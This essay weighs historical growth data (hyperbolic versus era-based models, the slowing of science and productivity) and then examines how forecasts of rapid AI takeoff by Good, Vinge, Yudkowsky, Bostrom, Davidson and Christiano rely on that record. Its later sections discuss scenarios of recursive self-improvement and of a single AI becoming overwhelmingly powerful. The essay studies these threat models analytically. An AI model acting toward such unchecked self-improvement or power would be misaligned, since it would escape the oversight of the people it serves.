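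In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the data for foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" and looks to archaeology for another test. Many scholars had believed in a burst of creativity about 50,000 years ago, which would split his single foraging era, but newer finds suggested that modern behaviour had developed gradually over a much longer time. This supports Hanson against believers in the burst but not against Roodman, because a smooth hyperbola has no burst there either.

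### Can the data tell a curve from a jump?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel compares hyperbolic growth with a single change of pace around the Industrial Revolution. He points out that Kremer's regression can't distinguish them, because any record with a lasting rise in its growth rate will seem to show growth increasing with size. This would be true even of a population that didn't grow before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year. A fair test must use data from before the change.

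Garfinkel let the growth rate depend on population raised to a power *b*, as in the doomsday formula, and fitted this to population estimates since 10,000 BC, adding later dates one at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, he couldn't distinguish *b* from zero, the value for exponential growth. When he gave longer periods more weight, *b* became positive, but mostly because of a single period, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. He also looked at studies that infer regional populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones. Many show a surge that the researchers attribute to intensive farming, often followed by a plateau or a decline.

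Garfinkel has other reasons for thinking that the pace of growth changed. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution, which is odd if population drives invention, because China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people. Before people burned coal on a large scale, they also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which may have kept growth low however many ideas they had. But Garfinkel thinks growth before industry was probably erratic, staying below some rough upper limit, and he doesn't insist on Hanson's steady eras. He mainly concludes that we know very little about growth in that period.

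Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong value of *b* by mostly testing Kremer's value of 1. Any positive value implies that growth reaches infinity in finite time, and Roodman's own estimate for output is about 0.55. With data up to 1700, Garfinkel's range for *b* is roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is good evidence against Kremer's value but doesn't distinguish exponential growth from hyperbolic growth with a smaller *b*.

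Christiano, who also defends the hyperbola, agreed that the population of AD 1 is too uncertain to use. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it by 13,000 over the previous 10,000 years, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 100 over those 10,000 years. The usual estimates imply about 40-fold growth over that period, so most of the evidence for acceleration would disappear.

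Without that evidence, Christiano prefers the hyperbola because it is simpler. Three exponentials have more adjustable numbers, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. He adds that they fit terribly after 1500, when the data are best, because growth rose over several centuries instead of all at once. Garfinkel answers that the figures up to 1800 are guesses for most of the world, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the growth. He also sees no reason why a transition lasting a few centuries should look like the sum of two exponentials. On Britain, Christiano argues that over such a long history, chance alone can easily put one region a few centuries ahead, which is nearly the same argument that Boas made about the two hemispheres.

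They agree more about farming, which Christiano accepts could have caused a real jump. If people's food is what they find plus what they grow, and only the amount they grow keeps increasing, growth will rise sharply once farming supplies much of the total. He knows of no comparably simple reason for a jump in the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the discussion, explained that total output may be a poor guide to when things changed. Even a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected it, because most of the economy was agricultural.

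Roodman concedes that speed-ups "may be best seen as episodic", partly because his own model has trouble with the surge after 1700. He objects that Hanson's sum of exponentials has no theory behind it. Taken literally, the sum implies that farming and industry already existed 2 million years ago but were too small to notice. In the four-term version, the whole farming economy would have fed less than one person before about 23,000 BC. Hanson reasonably suggests that a new era can begin only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, but his equations don't include this condition.

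Farming seems more likely than not to have caused a jump in growth, since there is a clear mechanism and some regional evidence. The data before 1700 are too poor to show whether industry was a second jump or the steep part of a smooth curve.

### How much warning there would be

On a smooth hyperbola, moderately fast growth comes before very fast growth. Suppose that growth is now 3% a year and that *b* is 0.55, as Roodman estimates. Growth would take about 30 years to reach 6%, another 15 to reach 12%, and nearly 8 more to reach 24%. Governments would have decades to notice the acceleration.

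A jump could come with much less warning. Hanson works through an example in which the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks and the change first becomes noticeable in 2041. Growth that year is 6% above its usual rate, so it might be 4.24% instead of 4%. The year before, it is less than 0.4% above the usual rate, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. By 2047, the economy has expanded by a larger factor in six years than in the previous 2 million.

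People might learn more by watching parts of the economy than by watching the total. Hanson thinks a new era starts in a small sector that grows at its own fast rate inside the old economy. His tentative example is science: the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. A sector that makes up a millionth of the economy needs about 20 doublings to match the rest. That takes 300 years if it doubles every 15 years, five years if it doubles every three months, and 14 months if it doubles every three weeks. Watching sectors would also produce many false alarms, because most that grow this fast slow down long before they affect total growth.

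What the last few decades imply also depends on which view is right. Christiano admits that the recent lack of acceleration is surprising if growth follows a hyperbola, so each further decade without acceleration should make us doubt the hyperbola more. If growth comes in eras, steady growth is normal between jumps and is little evidence about when, or whether, the next one will come. Garfinkel doubts the hyperbola, but he still thinks two past jumps alone would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more.

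## The case that progress is levelling off or slowing down

If growth comes in eras, the steady growth of the last century may be a pause before another jump, or it may be the middle of an S-curve, with slower growth to follow. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science had reached the middle of such a curve.

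### Price and the ceiling on science

Price counted journals, papers and scientists, and found that the number of each had doubled every 10 to 15 years since about the time of Newton. He put the total increase at a little less than a millionfold in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965). Merton and Garfield put it at a hundred-thousandfold in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the 1986 edition of Price's book. The roughly tenfold difference between these estimates amounts to only about three doublings out of 20.

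His explanation resembles Ogburn's account of invention. The average paper is cited once a year and a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones, so every 12 existing papers lead to one new paper a year, which is growth of about 8%. But this calculation describes the growth of science without explaining it. Citations received must always equal citations given, so a similar calculation works for any literature. If new papers began citing 30 earlier ones each, older papers would be cited more often, and the growth rate needn't change.

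Price argued that this growth couldn't last, because science would run out of people and money. According to a 1963 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, scientific workers already made up about 2% of the labour force, and research and development took about 2% of gross national product. Another hundredfold increase would require twice the entire labour force and twice the gross national product. In a passage quoted by Today in Science History, Price imagined "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" and put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

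Price exaggerated the urgency, because the economy grows too. If research spending doubles every 10 to 15 years while the economy grows by 3% a year, research would take roughly 100 to 200 years to go from 2% of the economy to all of it. But Price thought that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of that total. Tripling the number of good scientists would then take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money, which is more than the entire national product.

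In his 1965 paper, Price dated the start of the bend to about 1950. Since then, scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further below the old trend, although recovery from the war had hidden this at first. He expected "virtual breakdown" after about three doubling times, or 30 to 45 years, between 1980 and 1995. On a logistic curve, a quantity grows from a ninth of its ceiling to half of it in three doubling times, and its growth rate falls by a little under half. Price expected the breakdown only in the leading countries, and thought developing countries could keep world science growing at its usual rate.

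### Scientific output since 1963

World science kept growing. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases of publications up to 2018. Over the whole history of modern science, the number of publications grew by 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. After 1945 it doubled every 12.9 years in the physical and technical sciences and every 14.8 years in the life sciences. The literature was therefore still growing at about Price's rate more than twenty years after the latest date he gave for the breakdown. China, which published little in 1963, now publishes more papers than any other country.

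Bornmann and colleagues measure the running total of all publications, which responds slowly to a change in yearly output. If the total had been growing by 5% a year and yearly output had stopped rising in 2004, the total would still have grown by almost 3% in 2018. Their figures therefore rule out a breakdown in growth in the 1980s or 1990s, but not a recent slowdown.

An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz, *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), counts the older works that recent papers cite. In one of its fits, science grows by 0.3% a year before the 1750s, then by 3% until 1928 and about 9% until 2002, which would mean that it had sped up. But researchers mostly cite recent work, so the older literature looks smaller than it was. In the same fit, science shrinks by 26% a year after 2002, probably because researchers had not yet had time to cite the newest papers.

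The evidence for S-curves in single subjects is mixed. In *Revisiting De Solla Price*, Teli and Dutta (2020) collected 198 articles on the growth of particular literatures. About 35% of the growth patterns were exponential, 15% were logistic and 31% had no definite form. They count both the exponential and the logistic cases as support for Price, which is generous because only the logistic cases show the saturation he predicted.

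Price was closer to being right about money. Spending on research and development has stayed between about 2% and 3.6% of American output since he wrote, so it has grown only a little faster than the economy.

### Innovations per head

More papers don't necessarily mean more progress. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval weapons centre, tried to count the advances themselves in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The rate, averaged by decade, is highest around 1845. The curve he fitted peaks in 1873 and then falls throughout the twentieth century.

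He reasons that if technology had no limit, a growing stock of techniques would make each person ever more inventive. A falling rate of innovation therefore suggests a limit, set either by what is economically worth doing or by the human brain. He estimates that technology had reached 85% of its limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

Huebner concedes that the twentieth century had more innovations in total than the nineteenth. The table gives the yearly rates that follow from his own formula, which show how much this matters.

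| Year | World population, billions | Events per billion people | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

The number of events a year nearly doubled in the century after the supposed peak of innovation, and in 2000 it was still well above its 1873 level. The later decline in the total is also uncertain, since it depends on Huebner's choice of a bell-shaped curve. The area under such a curve is always finite, so he would have found a limit whatever the data looked like. A curve that fell towards some steady rate might have fitted nearly as well and would imply no limit.

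Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, replied that innovators are a shrinking percentage of the world's population. Most population growth was in poor countries, where few people had the chance to become scientists or engineers, so dividing innovations by total population makes innovators look less productive than they were. The futurist John Smart objected that more and more innovation takes place inside automated systems, where historians don't notice it. This may be true, but it is very hard to test.

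Huebner partly anticipated the objection about poor countries by also counting patents granted to American residents per head of the American population. This rate peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports that it had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. By 2019 it was about 510 patents per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at Huebner's peak. The decline he found has reversed, but this is weak evidence that inventiveness revived, because Congress and the courts had made patents easier to enforce and extended them to more kinds of software, and because, as with Ogburn's patent table, nobody knows how much the average patent was worth.

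### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Huebner admits that his list mixes large and small advances. It has 37 entries for space shuttle missions. Researchers can avoid judging importance by hand by looking at how later authors cite a work. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, does this for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

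They call a work disruptive if people who cite it stop citing the work it was based on. Over the five years after a paper appears, let *F* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. The index is

CD₅ = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*),

which runs from −1 to 1. If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its references, the index is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2.

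Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average disruption index fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 79% to 92% for patents between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. They also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so on their figures the average fell because there was much more ordinary work. Many people nonetheless took the fall to mean that science was running out of big ideas.

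Even the fall in the average is doubtful. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traces it to works that the databases list without references. For these works *B* and *R* are zero, so the index is exactly 1 once anyone cites them. A fault in the plotting software left these works out of the original charts of the index's distribution, but they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed the works that score exactly 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

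Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers and 100 patents whose database entries listed no references, and found references in the originals of 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. The missing references produced false scores of 1, which became rarer as record-keeping improved, and this lowered the average. In another test, they shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number of references in each work. Shuffling removes any information about whose ideas replaced whose, yet the average index declined in almost the same way.

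The economists Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found a related fault in the patent data, which leave out references to patents from before 1976. A patent from 1980 therefore seems to build on much less prior work than one from 2010. They attribute 88% of the decline in disruptive patents to this omission.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a significant decline remains after allowing for entries without references. The decline is statistically significant, but with millions of papers even very small differences would be. In their regression, having no recorded references raises a paper's index by 0.69, while papers from 1969 score only 0.013 lower than those from 1945. In the original study, the average for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010.

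Most of the original decline seems to come from faulty data, but as of 2026 the two sides still disagree about whether the small remainder reflects a real change in research. It could instead come from authors citing more works than they used to. When a paper has 50 references rather than five, later work that cites it is more likely to cite one of those references too, which lowers the paper's index even if its ideas are just as new.

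### Gordon's special century

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed what people could produce and how they lived much more than those since. Electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine, the telephone and modern medicine transformed nearly every part of daily life within a hundred years, whereas the computer and the internet mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work.

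Many of the earlier improvements could also happen only once. A household that carried its water from a well gains a great deal from its first tap but little from a second. Air travellers went no faster in 2016 than in the first jet airliners of the late 1950s. In an earlier paper, Gordon asks readers whether they would rather keep everything invented up to 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, or have everything invented since then as well but give up the plumbing. He expects nearly everyone to keep the plumbing.

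This is a persuasive way to compare the value of inventions, but it doesn't measure the pace of change, because he compares plumbing, which took many decades to spread, with only ten years of gadgets. His productivity figures are better evidence. Total factor productivity, in the last column, is the part of growth that more capital and better-educated workers don't explain. Economists use it as a rough measure of technological progress.

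| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Doubling time | Growth in total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 to 1920 | 1.8% | 39 years | 0.5% (from 1890) |
| 1920 to 1970 | 2.8% | 25 years | 1.9% |
| 1970 to 2014 | 1.6% | 43 years | 0.6% |

The figures support a slowdown after 1970, but the fast growth lasted only fifty years, not the full century. Gordon attributes the delay to the time it took to put the great inventions to use. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around electric motors. Someone who expects more from computers could make the same argument. Total factor productivity growth rose to about 1% a year between 1994 and 2004, as businesses adopted the internet, but fell to 0.4% in the following decade.

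The slowdown does not appear to be an error of measurement, although free services such as search engines and online maps hardly register in output. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown since 2004 had cost the United States at least $2.7 trillion a year in output, far more than any estimate he found of the internet's unmeasured benefits. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used information technology heavily. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* describes a growing number of scientists, scholars and investors who think the rapid spread of digital technology has misled the public about how slow progress has been in other fields.

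However, output can grow by a larger amount each year even when its percentage growth rate falls. If output per hour in 1970 is set at 100, Gordon's growth rates imply about 25 in 1920 and 203 in 2014. It rose by 75 in the 50 years before 1970 and by 103 in the 44 years after. The average yearly increase therefore grew by more than half, even though the percentage growth rate fell by over 40%.

Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by only 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. In the business sector, where it tends to grow a little faster than in the whole economy, it has grown by close to 2% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than he expected, but the period includes a pandemic and is too short to show that the slowdown has ended.

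### More researchers for the same growth

If progress slowed because societies had lost interest in research, they could speed it up by hiring more researchers. But they have hired many more. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compare the growth of technology with the effort that goes into it. They define research productivity by

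growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers.

They measure effective research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. If spending rises tenfold while the wage doubles, effective effort has risen fivefold. The measure also includes spending on laboratories and equipment, which a headcount would miss.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) explains that the growth rate stayed at about 35% a year while the number of people working on it rose to 18 times its 1971 level, so each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Had research productivity stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would have been doubling every 40 days. Slate Star Codex considers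 this so absurd that people should expect steady progress from a growing number of researchers, without supposing that science has gone wrong.

The pattern is similar elsewhere. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew fairly steadily for decades, while the research devoted to each at least tripled. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. Most of the fall in productivity is due to the growing number of researchers. Even if technology had kept growing at the same rate, research productivity would have fallen 23-fold. The growth rate itself fell by a factor of about 1.8 (41/23).

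The result also depends on measuring progress as a percentage. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher has become vastly more productive. Bloom and his co-authors use percentages because many economic theories assume that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and the paper provides strong evidence against that assumption.

A more serious objection is that each field may get harder while new fields keep appearing, as in Hart's succession of logistic surges. Someone who studied only steam engines would find falling research productivity just as electricity was taking off. Bloom and his co-authors tried to answer this by looking at individual firms, which can move into new products, and at the whole economy, which includes all fields. Research productivity fell in most firms and in the economy as a whole. New fields haven't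 been productive enough to offset the decline in the old ones, though a large new field might still do so.

Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, offers an explanation that Ogburn had touched on: as a field's knowledge grows, newcomers must learn more before they can add to it. If they specialise instead, they need larger teams to cover the same ground. Jones found that American inventors had become more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Another possibility is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Better teaching or search tools would reduce the burden of learning but wouldn't bring back the easy discoveries.

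### Three conclusions that are easily confused

This research is mainly evidence that progress *per researcher* is falling, though people often cite it as proof that technology is slowing down. The conclusion about researchers is well supported, as long as progress means percentage growth. But progress per researcher can fall while total progress stays constant, as happened with Moore's law over the period that Bloom and his co-authors studied, and roughly with crop yields.

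Total progress has slowed in one important sense. Since the early 1970s, productivity in the United States and other rich countries has grown by a smaller percentage a year than it did before, except in the years around 2000. But there is no good evidence that the absolute yearly gains have shrunk. Gordon's figures imply larger yearly gains in output per hour since 1970, and Huebner's formula gives more innovations a year in 2000 than in 1873. The evidence therefore counts heavily against the claim that growth rates are still rising in the leading economies, but it doesn't show that technology is close to a ceiling.

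Bloom and his co-authors' equation makes it possible to see what would happen if the number of researchers stopped growing. They let research productivity fall as the level of technology *A* rises:

growth rate of *A* = *cSA*^(−*β*),

where *S* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. For the American economy they estimate *β* at about 3. In Jones's equation, which Kremer adapted, this corresponds to a *φ* of about −2, so existing technology makes further improvement harder on balance, the opposite of what Ogburn supposed. If the number of researchers grows steadily, technology settles at a growth rate equal to theirs divided by *β*. Growth of 4% a year in research effort then sustains only about 1.3% in technology.

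Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers stops rising, as it eventually must if world population peaks and AI doesn't take over part of the work. Growth falls to 0.5% a year after 33 years and to 0.25% after 100. By then technology is 59% better than at the start, compared with 170% if growth had stayed at 1%. The equation has no ceiling, unlike the S-curves of Price and Huebner, so technology never stops improving, but each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

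## How arguments for rapid AI takeoff use the historical record

AI that can do research might remove the limit that the number of human researchers puts on growth, because copying software is much faster than raising and training scientists. People who expect a rapid takeoff often support the forecast with history, although the best-known argument for one doesn't rely on it. Some extend a past trend, some treat earlier jumps in growth as precedents, and others argue that AI would restart the feedback loop between people and ideas.

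### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in 1958 through *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, who had worked on the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which he wrote seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a formula becomes infinite, as the doomsday formula does in 2026. But Ulam gave no formula or date, and he didn't make clear which of them had used the word. Just before this passage, he quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so von Neumann doesn't seem to have thought endless progress was certain.

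The recollection doesn't mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann had also written about an "accelerating industrial revolution" in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He argued that it had reached a limit in the first half of the century, on safety rather than on technology itself. Industry had been able to spread over ever larger territories since the mid-eighteenth century, he wrote, and was now running out of room.

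In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

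This argument would work just as well if technology had improved at a constant rate since the stone age. But it needs designers to get better at least as fast as improvements get harder, a premise that Good's short statement leaves out. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better. If every later machine also improves on its designer by 10%, ability grows without limit. If each improvement is half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), ability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

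Good's mechanism doesn't imply a date either. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge used a historical trend to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extrapolated the steady improvement in computer hardware and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He relied on Good's mechanism to describe what would happen next. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essential part of the singularity.

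Vinge also said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further progress required. The record was mixed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) reports that the trend in single-processor speed broke down in 2004, while transistor density stayed on trend.

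### Extending a trend

Forecasting a takeoff by extrapolation requires an accurately measured curve and a reason to think its causes will keep operating until the forecast date. The doomsday formula failed because one of the causes of population growth changed when richer parents began to have fewer children.

AI could make past trends a poor guide to future progress, because it would change who does the research. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky reasoned that human engineers produced the trend, so engineers who think faster should produce a faster one.

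He illustrates this with a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose engineers take 18 months to double the speed of computers. If the engineers themselves run on those computers, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes 9 months and the third takes 4.5. Since

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36,

computers become infinitely fast after three years. Moore's law therefore predicts either steady exponential growth or infinity, depending on whether one assumes that a doubling takes 18 months on the calendar or 18 months of an engineer's thinking. Yudkowsky doesn't believe in the three years. He concludes only that progress should speed up.

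Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. Inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions for years, so the American central bank tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Employers and workers then came to expect higher prices, and the relationship shifted.

Someone who favours extrapolation could reply that faster researchers should push progress above the old trend, so the trend still gives a minimum. That is reasonable unless progress reaches physical limits or becomes much harder. But the forecast then no longer gives a specific date or the shape of the curve, which were its main attractions. A hardware trend may be a good guide only while people do most of the research.

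### Growth has jumped before

A more modest argument, from precedent, is that if growth rates have jumped before, another jump isn't absurd. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with this argument. He estimates that in early prehistory the human economy took about a million years to grow enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes.

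These figures make the rise in the growth rate look bigger than it was, because they measure how long the economy took to grow by a fixed amount. Between 5000 BC and today, that time fell by a factor of about 1.2 million. If 5 million people lived in 5000 BC and the world economy now grows by about 4% a year, that factor combines a roughly 30,000-fold increase in the economy's size with only a 40-fold increase in its percentage growth rate.

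Bostrom also uses Hanson's eras to calculate that another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. He grants that this seems fantastic, but says people in earlier eras might have found today's growth equally preposterous. But he puts little weight on the pattern, and writes that the case for machine superintelligence "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises or extrapolations from past economic growth".

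Karnofsky argued in 2021 that steady growth could not last another 10,000 years, which also counts against treating such growth as the safe default. But a century is only 1% of that time, so his argument gives little reason to expect a change in this century rather than a later one. It is also compatible with growth slowing down.

The argument from precedent works only if at least one past jump in growth was real and its cause could happen again. A contributor to an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Bostrom's book admits to having no good idea what was special about the two periods when growth jumped. Farming gave people a new supply of food, and industry gave them coal and machines. If the jumps had nothing else in common, they provide little evidence about whether software could cause another.

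Bostrom could answer that if nobody knows what caused past jumps in growth, nobody can show that the cause is absent now. That is enough to defeat a confident claim that growth will stay near 3%, but it doesn't show how likely another jump is, when it might come, or whether AI would cause it.

### A feedback loop that AI could restore

In his 2021 report on explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of at least 30% a year, Davidson makes more of the past, because he uses it as evidence for a mechanism. The argument needs four premises:

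1. For most of history, the loop between people and ideas drove growth.
2. The loop weakened when people stopped turning extra output into more children.
3. AI can replace people in research and production, and companies can turn extra output into more AI.
4. The returns to research are high enough for the restored loop to raise the percentage growth rate.

A country that doubles its income doesn't double its number of children, but a company that doubles its income can buy roughly twice as many computer chips. If each chip does the work of a certain number of researchers, the supply of researchers grows with output again, as it did in Kremer's model.

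History is relevant mainly to the first two premises. The fall in birth rates is very well documented. The evidence for the older loop is weaker, though Kremer's comparison of separated regions gives it some support. AI could create a new loop even if the older one doesn't explain every period of history.

The most serious historical objection is that the record of rich countries since the late nineteenth century is more relevant than the record since 10,000 BC. The data are much better, and these countries have done most of the world's research. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, even as electricity, cars, computers and the internet automated work that people used to do. AI might also keep the growth rate from falling without producing a lasting rise.

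Davidson has a good reply. Standard economic models explain steady growth partly by assuming that the number of workers grows slowly whatever happens to output. When he lets machines replace workers in those models, many of them predict explosive growth. So we should expect a century of steady growth while people do the research, and we can infer little from it about an economy in which machines do the research instead.

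But this reply depends heavily on the third premise. Over the last century, machines took over a great deal of work without raising the growth rate, so AI could be useful in most jobs and still not speed up growth. If research still depends on tasks that only people can do, the number of people may continue to limit growth.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether the past is comparable

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). They disagreed most about whether a single AI would go suddenly, without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson still expected fast growth, and forecast that the next era's economy would take between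 a week and a month to double.

Hanson took what psychologists call the outside view, predicting a case from the results of similar past cases instead of from its own details. For example, people who remember when they finished their Christmas shopping last year predict this year's date better than people who plan each trip. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

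Hanson also looked for a past attempt at rapid self-improvement and found one in the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a small team or a single AI would struggle to outpace everyone else, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

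Yudkowsky thought the outside view works when the past cases have similar causes, as in predicting when Christmas shopping will be finished, but fails when the causes change. Engelbart's team improved its tools but still thought with ordinary human brains. People have invented writing and science, yet their brains are much the same as the first farmers' were. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the thing that does the improving, which has hardly ever happened before. Yudkowsky therefore found it odd that Hanson would predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next great invention is a superintelligent AI or a series of pills that each add five IQ points. Hanson answered that his estimate covered all the possible inventions together, and that different inventions could lead to different growth rates.

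Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the process that produces inventions matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. But in Hanson's data the three increases are similar. This is a sensible kind of test, though the data on early humans are too poor for the result to be strong evidence. Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of eras would not continue roughly as before.

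In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restates the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. The important number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because a few neutrons in every thousand emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could stay safe because he understood how neutrons behave, but someone who only extrapolated from the earlier readings would have had no warning of such rapid growth.

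Yudkowsky then considers the objection that the world is already full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and that this has produced roughly exponential growth for decades. On this view *k* is only slightly above one, and there is no reason to expect that moving from brains to computers would raise it. He replies that nobody has yet been able to reinvest the gains in larger or faster brains. He adds that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence can't have become enormously harder to produce at each step.

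The first part of this reply is strong, but the evidence from evolution is weak. It compares two intervals whose boundaries depend on how scientists name fossils, and steps that were easy for evolution may not be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also lists counterexamples, such as chess programs, whose ratings rise by only a fixed amount each time their computing power doubles. He concludes that no single law of growth covers every case, and that researchers should model the causes of each.

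His argument doesn't depend on recent acceleration, either. Much like Gordon, he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he still expects an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky seems right that we can't infer from trends produced by human researchers how fast much better researchers would work. But this leaves little evidence for his own forecast, and Hanson is right to ask that a new theory first be shown to work on familiar cases. Growth data can't settle their main disagreement, because world output could double in a month whether one AI project or a million companies did the work. A better guide is how widely past gains spread. Hanson argues that farming and industry left competitors less unequal than earlier transitions did, because people could copy one another more easily. Whether that applies to AI depends on how well its developers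 can keep their methods secret.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

People who argued about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often meant different things, so Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

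The word "complete" matters because when output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same date, unless it fell earlier in that period. The test is therefore nontrivial only if the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins.

Christiano takes from economic history both his measure, world output, and his expectation that growth will speed up without skipping the intermediate rates. Smooth hyperbolic growth passes his test, which requires a four-year doubling to end before the first one-year doubling starts. The gap between them is about five and a half years with Roodman's estimate of *b* = 0.55, and two years with Kremer's value of 1. A sharp jump can fail the test. If an economy that doubles every 15 years contains a new sector that doubles every three months, as in Hanson's simple sum, the first four-year doubling ends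 only two months before the first one-year doubling ends, when the one-year doubling is already under way.

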